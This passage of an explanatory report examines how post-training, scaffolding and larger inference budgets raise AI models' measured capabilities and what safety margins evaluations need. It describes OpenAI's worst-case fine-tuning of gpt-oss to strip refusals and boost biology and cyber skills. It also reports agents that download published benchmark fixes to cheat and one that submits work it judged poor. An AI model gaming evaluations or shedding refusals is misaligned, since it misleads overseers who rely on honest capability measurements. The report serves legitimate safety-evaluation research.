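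Minerva's results are more extreme still, with a straight-line trend giving a gain of 1,700 on one hard mathematics test from the scientific text alone. The gain rises to 1.2 million with majority voting, in which the model answers many times and submits its most common answer. On a test of school mathematics problems, voting raises the gain only from 5 to 6. Davidson and colleagues regard some of these estimates as implausibly high and suspect that the straight line doesn't fit. The two tests with small gains are easier than the other two, and one of the easier tests also covers mathematics, so difficulty seems to explain the contrast better than subject does.

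InstructGPT's figure of 3,900 has a different problem, which is that it comes from human raters' preferences between answers, and the training was designed to win those preferences. On many standard language tests, the same training brought no gain. A forecaster who treated the figure as a general measure would conclude that a small amount of fine-tuning improved a model more than several generations of scaling.

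None of the tests in the table measures a dangerous capability. They cover short questions, school and university mathematics, small programs and instruction following, and most of the models date from 2020 to 2023. Expressing gains as training compute also doesn't work for tasks that a model can't do at all without post-training enhancements, and dangerous-capability evaluations include many of these. The figures are better evidence that techniques that need little compute can have large effects than they are a guide to how much a particular threat will grow.

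### Why gains don't simply multiply

Suppose two enhancements are each worth a factor of 5. If they correct unrelated weaknesses, a model with both might perform like one with 25 times the training compute. If they correct the same weakness, the second has little left to do, and the combined gain may be barely more than 5. A simple way to express the overlap is

combined gain = g₁ × g₂ᵐ

where g₁ is the larger gain, g₂ is the smaller, and m runs from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for none. With m at 0.6, two fivefold gains combine to about 13.

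Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns but found few papers that measured enhancements both separately and together. Their largest figure, 3,900 for InstructGPT, is the product of 30 for the demonstrations and 130 for the preference training. That product is right only if demonstrations would help a model 130 times larger by the same factor. AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, provides partial evidence about adding techniques one after another. A version with a billion parameters solved 6.7% of problems at first and 12.4% after five changes to its fine-tuning, two of which produced most of the improvement. A sixth technique, which grouped similar programs before choosing among them, left the rate at 12.2%.

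A more direct test of whether gains multiply comes from pre-training. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured several improvements to network design and training methods separately, then together. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold total gain, but the measured total was 7.9-fold. The models were tiny and the changes weren't post-training enhancements, so the exact shortfall may not carry over to post-training gains in larger models. Still, multiplying can overstate the total nearly threefold even when one team measures everything the same way.

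Gundlach and colleagues also replace the single gain with a function of compute, because an improvement may be worth more at one scale than at another. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than an older design called the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a better level. Post-training gains can also vary with scale. Chain of thought generally helped larger models more, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools at all. A forecaster who applies an old factor to a planned model ten times larger assumes that the factor stays constant, an assumption the 2023 survey deliberately avoided.

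When a gain changes with scale, its size in training compute can depend on how it is defined. It could be the extra compute a plain model would need to match the enhanced one, or the reduction in compute at which the enhanced model would only match the plain one. These can differ because the first involves a larger plain model and the second a smaller enhanced one.

### Can the gains be turned into a trend?

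A forecaster needs to know how fast gains accumulate on one model after its release. In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate this rate in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. They were working with SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, and were especially interested in models that had been published or stolen.

They first reduced each published gain to their guess of what it would be on an average task. For example, they estimated that WebGPT's browser was equivalent to 20 times as much training compute for answering questions, but they counted it as 8 times because question answering is only one kind of work. For chain of thought they chose 3, between the original estimate and the lower one. They chose 1.5 for majority voting, although it had seemed very powerful for Minerva, because results from another model on five tests implied gains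 of only 1.4 to 2.

Next they sorted the techniques into the survey's five types and combined those within each type, using a guess about how far each new technique overlapped with earlier ones. By late 2023 the totals were 169 for fine-tuning data, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. They combined the five types by counting the largest in full and raising each of the others to a smaller power:

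total gain = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.13

The 0.6 was a judgement about overlap, and each later exponent is 0.6 times the one before. The formula gives about 45,000 for the late 2023 totals. Replacing 0.6 with 0.3 gives about 1,200, and replacing it with 0.8 gives about 2.4 million. Multiplying the five totals without exponents would give more than 800 million.

The trend over time depends on the same guess. With a value of 0.6, the total grew tenfold each year. Lifland and colleagues considered values from 0.3 to 0.8 defensible, which give growth of fourfold to fortyfold a year. They asked readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously and concluded that the data were insufficient without new experiments.

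There are good reasons to accept that advice. The papers behind the trend used different base models, so the trend doesn't follow any single model through time, which is what someone worried about stolen weights would want to know. Later techniques also tended to use more compute per task, so part of the apparent progress comes from using more compute. LATS used about 168 times the compute of a plain answer, according to its developers, rather than the 80 times estimated in the 2023 survey. The trend also leaves out some gains, because the search must have missed some techniques and nobody could express the effects of others in compute. Lifland and colleagues expected the errors in the two directions to roughly cancel, without evidence that they do. Their write-up, which they call incomplete, also has at least one unexplained jump, where the total for fine-tuning data rises from 30 to 134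 at a technique they rate as adding nothing to the earlier ones.

A total of 45,000 for an average task also seems too large. Lifland and colleagues think it practically impossible that any enhancement could bring GPT-2 up to GPT-4's level in competitive programming, which would cap GPT-2's gain on that task below 10,000. Gains on one model must slow down at some point, but we can't tell when from the record because researchers usually move to a newer model first.

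By the end of the project, the researchers came to think that training compute was a seriously flawed unit for measuring these gains, and that the flaws grew worse over longer periods. For example, a future GPT-6 with no internet access might never match GPT-4 with a browser on tasks that require acting online, however much compute was used to train it. They recommended measuring performance directly on tests relevant to the danger in question, keeping the base model fixed and adding the enhancements in different combinations.

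### Reasoning training and later estimates

The most useful newer estimates concern reasoning training, the reinforcement learning that taught OpenAI's o1 and later models to reason at length. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares o1 with GPT-4o, which it was probably built on. GPT-4o scored 48% on difficult science questions and 50% on hard school mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77% and 95%.

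In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expressed these gains as an equivalent increase in pre-training compute. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models against their pre-training compute, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's. An S-shaped curve is more realistic than a straight line because scores can't go above 100%. On the science questions, the gain was equivalent to using about 9 times as much compute. Across three tests and several pairs of models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

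That is a wide range, and each step in the method adds uncertainty. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't said exactly which model each reasoning model came from. Few models have both public scores and usable estimates of training compute. The curve also ignores improvements in pre-training methods between models, which could make the estimated gain too low. Still, the gain seems to apply more broadly than most gains in the 2023 survey. Epoch AI found improvement on all but about a tenth of the benchmarks it checked, though benchmarks tend to consist of questions with checkable answers, where reasoning training works best.

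Some of the gain comes from extra thinking at inference time. For Claude, Epoch AI attributed roughly equal shares to the training and to a larger thinking budget, so a tenfold total gain would be about threefold from each. This division is unclear, because the trained model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended thinking off. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* attributes a smaller share to training. At an equal number of tokens, reinforcement learning raised the score on the hard mathematics problems by just 6 percentage points. The rest came from longer reasoning, though the training had also taught the model to reason effectively in chains up to 30 times as long. A forecaster who uses the tenfold figure therefore has to assume that users will pay for the longer answers.

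The one-time compute used for post-training has risen too. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically took less than 1% as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* reports an estimate of about 20% for the reasoning training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with scores close to o1's, though that training still cost only about a million dollars. When post-training takes a noticeable share of the compute, the extra compute offsets part of the gain. If the gain is g and post-training uses a fraction s of the pre-training compute, the gain per unit of total compute is g/(1 + s). A tenfold gain therefore falls to about 8.3 if post-training uses 20% as much compute as pre-training, and to 5 if it uses the same amount. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI chose to expand post-training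 for GPT-5 because it offered better returns than more pre-training.

Developers' own figures point to a large effect as well. In December 2026, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's record of pre-training loss and warned that loss doesn't register what reinforcement learning adds. The Japanese news report oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives examples from the post, using Anthropic's index of general capability:

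| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A forecaster who had predicted GPT-4o's loss perfectly still could not have known from it whether the finished model would score 127, as GPT-4o did, or 142.5, as o1 did. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o1 and still scored lower. If we compare a small enhanced model with a large plain one, o1's gain, measured in training compute, should therefore exceed the ratio of GPT-4.5's training compute to GPT-4o's, but OpenAI has published neither number. On a similar index, Epoch AI found that the best models without reasoning training improved by about 6 points a year, so the 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1 would equal roughly two and a half years of that progress.

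Other recent estimates are higher, but they measure progress from one model to the next. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year from 2023 to 2025. Developers achieve these reductions by training a new model with better data and methods, often with help from the outputs of a stronger model. The rate includes some post-training gains, but it can't be used to estimate how much one model's abilities grow after release, because someone holding an old set of weights can't go back and improve its pre-training.

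The newer estimates don't much change the old range of 5 to 30 times. The central figure for reasoning training falls inside it, and comes from stronger models and a broader technique. But that figure covers only one technique, so it can't replace a survey of many, and neither source estimates the combined gain from all available techniques. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes only three estimates for post-training in its list of estimates of AI software progress: the 2023 survey, the tenfold figure for reasoning models, and an informal figure of threefold a year from Anthropic's safety policy, given without reasoning.

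In 2023, reasoning training would have been a gain made after a model's release, and few people allowed for it. Developers now plan it before pre-training starts, so the model's predicted score at release should include the gain from reasoning training, which is equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute.

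## How much do post-training and scaffolding add to one model?

In March 2024, METR published the kind of direct measurement that Lifland and colleagues recommended, holding the base model fixed. It used GPT-4, which is now far behind the frontier, but the design separates what a developer's post-training adds from what an outside team can add afterwards.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

To estimate roughly how large the safety margin in its example protocol should be, METR tested three versions of GPT-4 in the same simple scaffold: the raw base model, the version OpenAI first released, and OpenAI's June 2023 update. It then kept the June version and improved the scaffold. METR left out GPT-4 Turbo because that model probably had a different base, in which case post-training alone could not explain a better score.

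The four scaffolds roughly followed METR's own progress over the previous year:

1. The basic scaffold read the model's chosen action from its text and could only run shell commands and Python.
2. The second used OpenAI's chat format and its built-in method for calling tools.
3. The third added web browsing, file editing, image viewing and aids to structured reasoning, along with better prompts.
4. The fourth had the model propose eight actions at every step and took the one that a reward model scored highest. METR had trained this reward model on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

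The 195 tasks fell into 12 families, such as repairing a faulty server, solving programming puzzles, building a small web service and answering hard questions using a browser. METR had not used any of them while building its agents. Each attempt had a budget of 500,000 tokens, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needed. Success rates had levelled off by that point.

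| Agent | Success rate | Who added the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, basic scaffold | 5% ± 2 | |
| June 2023 version, basic scaffold | 30% ± 6 | OpenAI |
| June 2023 version, METR's best scaffold | 38% ± 6 | METR |

Before rounding, OpenAI's post-training added 26 percentage points, about as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold. METR's own work added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make a model much more capable once it has been competently fine-tuned to act as an agent, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

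A gain that isn't statistically significant isn't necessarily small. If we treat the two error ranges as independent, METR's improvement was 8 points, give or take about 8.5, so the data fit anything from no gain to about 16 points. The true range is probably narrower, because both agents attempted the same tasks. But a safety margin depends on the upper end of the range, which the experiment was too small to estimate precisely.

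METR gave two reasons why it might have overstated the gains. First, it chose tasks that it expected to be at the right difficulty for its agents, and kept some task families only after an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo solved at least one task in them, which could exaggerate the differences between agents. Second, it spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the 5% may be too low. Better prompts would reduce OpenAI's contribution but wouldn't change METR's 8 points.

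The figures might be too low, mostly as estimates of what outsiders can add. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which supported training the model to imitate examples but not reinforcement learning. METR also skipped some obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning on human demonstrations of the tasks. The tasks themselves had little to do with dangerous capabilities. Question answering and reasoning made up 61% of the weighted score, cybersecurity 2% and machine-learning research 1%. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 less on dangerous skills than on everyday ones, which would leave outsiders easier gains in the dangerous skills.

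METR's limited access turned out to matter a lot. GPT-4o was already competently fine-tuned, yet OpenAI soon used reasoning training to produce the much stronger o1, probably starting from GPT-4o. METR's interpretation therefore applies to what a small team could do in 2024 with prompts, tools and a fine-tuning service, but not to fine-tuned models in general. Someone with the weights, a new training method and enough computing power could still improve such a model a great deal.

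In the same experiment, METR also ran two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and a LangChain version of ReAct, with the same model. Both did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold. This matters for every later comparison of scaffolds, because a large difference may arise because one scaffold is bad rather than because the other is very good.

### Do commercial scaffolds hide a reserve of capability?

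Companies now put far more engineering into scaffolds, such as the software agents Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI, than METR did in 2024. METR measures most time horizons with two general scaffolds of its own, and critics have argued that it therefore underestimates what the same models can do in commercial products. If they are right, a model could cross a capability threshold in ordinary use while its official measurement stayed well below it.

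METR (2026) tested this by re-measuring two models in their developers' scaffolds. METR's ReAct scaffold is a plain action loop. Before every action, its Triframe scaffold has one subagent advise on strategy, several others propose actions, and another group rate the proposals. Of the developers' scaffolds, Codex is also a plain loop, but with longer prompts and a better file editor, while Claude Code lets the main agent choose when to start subagents.

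METR estimated the uncertainty with the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random resamplings of the data. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the resamplings, so neither scaffold was clearly better. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% of them. METR had also seen no major improvement in earlier trials of commercial scaffolds with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

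Transcripts suggest why the extra engineering didn't help. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though no user was present. On one task, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Developers build these products for people who check in and correct the agent, but the agents in METR's test work alone. An attacker who supervises an agent closely might get more from a commercial scaffold than METR's test would show.

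METR gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, and its preliminary result barely changed, so a tight token budget probably wasn't holding it back. Another limit of the test is that METR used the ordinary GPT-5 rather than the version OpenAI had tuned for Codex. METR's researcher doubted that the tuned version would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling would matter to a developer whose model is just below a threshold.

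The best evidence for the critics comes from CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. The benchmark's team had reported 42% for Opus 4.5 in its own scaffold, CORE-Agent. In December 2025, the team's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported that Nicholas Carlini had scored 78% by running the same model in Claude Code. It also reported a score of 95%, but the rise from 78% came from fixing grading errors.

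Sonnet 4 scored 33% in CORE-Agent and 47% in Claude Code, and Sonnet 4.5 went from 44% to 62%, but Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower in Claude Code. The team suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

Later results fit the first explanation better. On a corrected version of the test, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports 100% for Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent, compared with 92.3% in Claude Code. GPT-5.4, however, did about 44 points worse in CORE-Agent than in OpenAI's Codex. If CORE-Agent's instructions held back stronger models in general, Opus 4.6 should have done worse there too. An evaluator who had tried only CORE-Agent could not have told from GPT-5.4's score alone that the scaffold was a very poor match for the model.

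### One model in several scaffolds

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects other large differences between scaffolds. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of long software tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, independent testers found differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. But *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that on the same set, Opus 4.5 did almost as well in mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code, as in a much more elaborate one.

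Few of these comparisons show whether the scaffold caused the difference, because an agent's score also varies between runs of the same setup. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues in which ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. Liu and Han therefore ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and the open-source OpenCode, and repeated runs of every model with the setup unchanged. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks, after repairing or removing hundreds of faulty tasks from the original benchmark.

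| Model | Tasks | Lowest score | Highest score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% (standard scaffold) | 55.4% (Claude Code) | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 76.8% (mini-SWE-agent) | 77.6% (OpenHands) | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 391 from SWE-bench Verified | 93.1% (mini-SWE-agent) | 95.1% (Claude Code) | Liu and Han |
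| Qwen3.8-27B | 445 from SWE-bench Verified | 70.1% (OpenCode) | 79.3% (mini-SWE-agent) | Liu and Han |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | The 45 hardest in SWE-bench Verified | 46% (mini-SWE-agent) | 60% (OpenCode) | Liu and Han |
| GLM-5.3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 95.6% (mini-SWE-agent) | 96.6% (Pi) | Dan and colleagues |
| Kimi K3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 96.0% (Pi) | 97.7% (OpenCode) | Dan and colleagues |
| Inkling | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 84.1% (Pi) | 91.6% (OpenCode) | Dan and colleagues |

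Liu and Han found no scaffold that was best across models. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as repeating a run with the same scaffold. On the larger set, eight of the twelve differences between two scaffolds were within 5 points, even allowing for uncertainty. The choice of model usually matters much more. In a benchmark by Sun and colleagues that Liu and Han cite, scores varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds with one model and by 16.8 points across twelve models in one scaffold.

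High scores explain some of the small differences between scaffolds. Kimi K3 can't gain much from a better scaffold on a test where it already solves 97% of tasks. But Opus 5.5 had room to improve on the 45 hardest tasks in Liu and Han's study, and it still solved only 36 to 38 of them whichever scaffold it used. Inkling, the weakest of Dan and colleagues' three models, varied most, solving 21 of 51 especially hard tasks in one scaffold and 32 in another.

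The large exceptions often have specific causes. Qwen3.8-27B did badly in OpenCode partly because its answers hit a length limit and OpenCode didn't prompt it to continue. Zheng and colleagues, also cited by Liu and Han, saw one scaffold's score rise from 19.1% to 73.4% when they connected it to the benchmark properly. Cheating can also produce a false gain, for example when a scaffold's web search tool helps the model find a published answer. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the internet.

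Continued work on a scaffold may add little when the model stays the same. Ben Sghaier and colleagues, whose results Liu and Han summarise, tested 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold with a fixed model. The later releases used nearly twice as many tokens but did not score significantly higher. This is only one scaffold, but if the model had a large reserve of untapped capability, the developers' continued work should have produced at least some improvement.

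The evidence suggests that better general scaffolding would not greatly improve capable models' performance on software tasks. It also supports a smaller concern that any single scaffold may suit a new model poorly. An evaluator can reduce that risk by trying several scaffolds, including the developer's own, before release. Such differences between scaffolds are mostly part of the elicitation gap.

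These coding results may not hold for other kinds of work. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how far different scaffolds agree on which models are best. It estimates agreement at 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of using websites, though the second figure is very uncertain. Developers have also done more to train models and refine scaffolds for software engineering than for any other work. METR's 2024 worry about skills that developers have trained less still applies to planning laboratory work, for example, and the coding comparisons cannot show whether that worry is justified.

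### New releases on an old base

Developers sometimes release a new model built on the same pre-trained weights as the last one, and the difference in scores gives a rough measure of what further training added. SpaceXAI, the company formerly called xAI, released Grok 4.6 on 12 August 2026, five weeks after Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the release of Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) gives scores for both:

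| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 56 | 61 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 54% | 65.9% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 56.6% | 61.3% |
| CursorBench 3.2 | 66.7% | 69.9% |
| APEX-Agents | 47.1% | 57.5% |
| APEX-SWE | 53.6% | 56.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 15.7% | 26% |
| Harvey LAB | 12.9% | 15.8% |

Comparing Grok 4.5 with Grok 4.6 doesn't isolate the effect of post-training. Before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, SpaceXAI gave Grok 4.6 a longer "supplemental training run" than Grok 4.5, with new technical and engineering data and an improved training method. The company doesn't say how much each stage contributed. Press coverage treated Grok 4.6 as extended training of the earlier model, but SpaceXAI doesn't state outright that both models started from identical weights.

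The gains range from about 3 to 12 points on tests that the company chose to publish, and they are larger than most of the scaffold differences above. The two releases were a little over a month apart, although the work may have started earlier. SpaceXAI also used Grok 4.5 to write new training examples for its successor. A developer with a good model and its own computing power can evidently keep improving it quickly.

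Outsiders can do the same with open weights. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes starting from Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had already post-trained and released. Cursor continued pre-training the model on a large dataset of mostly code, then applied reinforcement learning on software tasks inside its own scaffold. The model's score rose from 36.0 to 61.3 on CursorBench, a test built from Cursor engineers' real work. On the public Terminal-Bench, it rose to 61.7 from either 47.3 or 50.8, as the report gives two scores for the original model.

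The 25 points on CursorBench probably overstate the general improvement, since Cursor designed the test and trained the model on similar work in the same scaffold. The 11 to 14 points on Terminal-Bench are a better guide to how much a well-funded outsider added. Cognition's later gains on Kimi K3 were smaller, perhaps because Moonshot had left less room for improvement. This explanation is only a guess, since the comparison involves two companies and different tests.

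Cursor also reports that training raised both the average score and the best score among several attempts. In its setting, reinforcement learning seemed to help the model find new solutions as well as produce familiar ones more often. In an experiment on a smaller model, Cursor found that the more computing power it used for continued pre-training, the better the model did after an identical run of reinforcement learning. How much outsiders can add to a model therefore depends partly on how much they are willing to spend, and one successful attempt doesn't show the limit.

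Continued pre-training fits the term "elicitation" even less well than reinforcement learning does, because it teaches the model new material by the same method as pre-training. A margin for published or stolen weights still has to cover it.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Whereas Cursor was trying to make a better product, OpenAI tried in 2025 to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it was about to release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which used a nearly finished version of the larger, 120-billion-parameter model.

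OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain an existing model but could not build one as good from scratch. They then played this attacker, using the company's best reinforcement-learning methods. They trained one version of the model to comply with harmful requests and to do well in biology with a web browser, and another to solve cybersecurity challenges with a browser and a command line. OpenAI did not release either version.

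For comparison, the researchers used three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. In biology, High means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

In biology, the extra training raised scores substantially, partly because the released model had refused to answer some questions. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the training it passed the approximate expert score of 20%. It remained below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had made training data for that skill. The trained model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and below it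 on the other three. On four further tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

The cybersecurity version barely improved. Its score on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, but the gain could be due to chance. In five simulated networks, where an agent has to chain many steps together, the original model, the trained one and o3 never succeeded without hints. The researchers also tried training on successful examples and having the model choose among several possible next actions, but neither method added more than four points.

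Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gain to removing refusals and to browser access. Neither could help much in cybersecurity, because gpt-oss had never refused those tasks and the browser gave useful information in only 4% of attempts. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as using time poorly or giving up too early on a good idea, and OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to act as an agent. This agrees with METR's 2024 interpretation and is stronger evidence, because Wallace and colleagues had the weights and much better methods.

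Cursor's large gain in coding shows why the result doesn't generalise to every outsider. Cursor had a large collection of code and a wide range of tasks, whereas Wallace and colleagues had 264 cybersecurity challenges to train on, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple scaffolds and acknowledge that more elaborate ones have helped in other work. They also didn't restore the biological material that OpenAI filtered out of the pre-training data. A later attacker with more data and a better general training method might get further, especially in cybersecurity, where the model's weaknesses were mostly general.

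OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the adversarially trained model did not reach the High threshold in either area. Wallace and colleagues also concluded that releasing the model would add little to the biological capabilities already available from open models. New methods would probably affect this second conclusion less, because they would also improve rival models. Wallace and colleagues had underestimated those rivals, because they gave none of them the same adversarial training. The High threshold is fixed, however, so a method invented in 2026 could still raise a copy of gpt-oss above it, even if other models improved as well.

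### Whose gains does a margin have to cover?

Developers themselves produced some of the largest of these gains, including OpenAI's 26 points on GPT-4 and SpaceXAI's improvement from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6. If a developer commits to retesting after each substantial run, the margin for such gains only has to cover the period until the next test. Testing once a year would require a far larger margin, because SpaceXAI released those two models only five weeks apart.

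Customers of a hosted model produced smaller gains on average, with occasional large ones where the first scaffold had been a poor choice. Someone outside the original evaluation team found the jump from 42% to 78% on CORE-Bench, but Anthropic could have measured the higher score itself because it supplied both the model and the scaffold. If a developer's forecast assumes its own best scaffold, the margin has to cover only what customers might add beyond that.

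People who have the model's weights are the hardest to account for. Developers can imitate them before release, as OpenAI did, but Cursor's results suggest that a convincing imitation needs a large budget and plenty of relevant data. Developers can also use only the training methods available at the time, so the margin has to cover methods that do not exist yet.

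## How much does a larger inference budget add?

Someone who can't retrain a model or build a better scaffold can still pay for the model to run longer. A model that fails a task within a million tokens may solve it within ten million, so its score depends partly on the evaluator's token limit. Brown's *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* argues that a single score doesn't show this dependence, and that developers' safety frameworks should account for people who spend heavily on each task.

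### Performance as a curve

To see how the budget affects a score, an evaluator can give the model one large budget and record how many tokens it had used when it first solved each task. The score at any smaller budget t is then

S(t) = (attempts that succeeded within t tokens) / (all attempts)

Suppose a model attempts a task five times. Three attempts succeed, after 400,000, 3 million and 8 million tokens, and two fail. The model's score is 20% with a budget of 1 million tokens per attempt, 40% with 5 million and 60% with 10 million. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, it is a lower bound on what the model could score with more tokens.

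AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests by AISI and the security company Irregular. It reports that in AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI illustrates this with a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, or a little over 5 points per doubling. At that rate, going from 25 to 50 million tokens adds as much as going from 1 to 2 million, but uses 25 times as many extra tokens. Each further gain takes more tokens than the last, but there is no obvious budget at which an evaluator can stop.

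### Gains beyond the usual budgets

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026) measured these curves for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They ran three Anthropic and three OpenAI models on five of the benchmarks. For the other two, which test hacking, they reused AISI's earlier results, from ten models on one and five on the other. The newest model dates from April 2026.

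On the five main benchmarks, every model used the same simple scaffold and made ten attempts at each task, five with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five without. Whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced older parts with a summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, but the attempt ended if it gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

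The team compared the score at its largest budget with the score at the budget that published evaluations usually allow. For evaluations that limit time or turns instead of tokens, the team checked how many tokens its own runs had used by that limit. Where published budgets varied, it used the upper end of the range. The last column below shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget tested | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
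|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | About 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | About 6 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | About 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Long software tasks | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | About 1 |
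| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | About 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores gained little because the token budget grew by only just over a third, from 7.3 to 10 million. Over that range, they rose faster per tenfold increase in budget than scores on Humanity's Last Exam did. SWE-Bench Pro scores, by contrast, were close to flat, which fits METR's finding that four times as many tokens barely changed Opus 4.5's result in Claude Code. HealthBench scores hardly changed even when the budget grew more than 600-fold.

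The FrontierMath figure is the least certain. The team used only 12 problems, so solving one more of them on every attempt would add 8.3 points. The problems also come from the benchmark's public set, so newer models may have been trained on some of them.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises the same research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The gains in the table are smaller because McFadyen and colleagues start counting at 7.3 million tokens on one benchmark and 16 million on the other, after most of the improvement has already happened. Many attempts are unfinished at 1 million tokens, since the budget counts everything the model reads as well as what it writes, and the scaffold feeds the history of the task back to it at every turn. AISI doesn't specify whether its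 25% means percentage points or a proportional increase, which would be only 12.5 points for a score that starts at 50%.

Published evaluations on SWE-Bench Pro allow between 50 and 250 turns, which McFadyen and colleagues convert to about 470,000 and 16 million tokens. A forecaster who extrapolates from 50-turn scores needs to add a substantial allowance for larger budgets, while one who starts from 250-turn scores needs to add almost none for the same benchmark. Forecasters often can't tell which case applies, because 42 of the 61 published sources the team checked gave no token limit.

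### Repeated answers and feedback

A larger budget also lets a model submit more than one answer. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was correct. In the runs without feedback, the model received only a message that its answer had been saved, and continued. In the runs with feedback, it was told whether each answer was correct, and the attempt ended at the first correct one.

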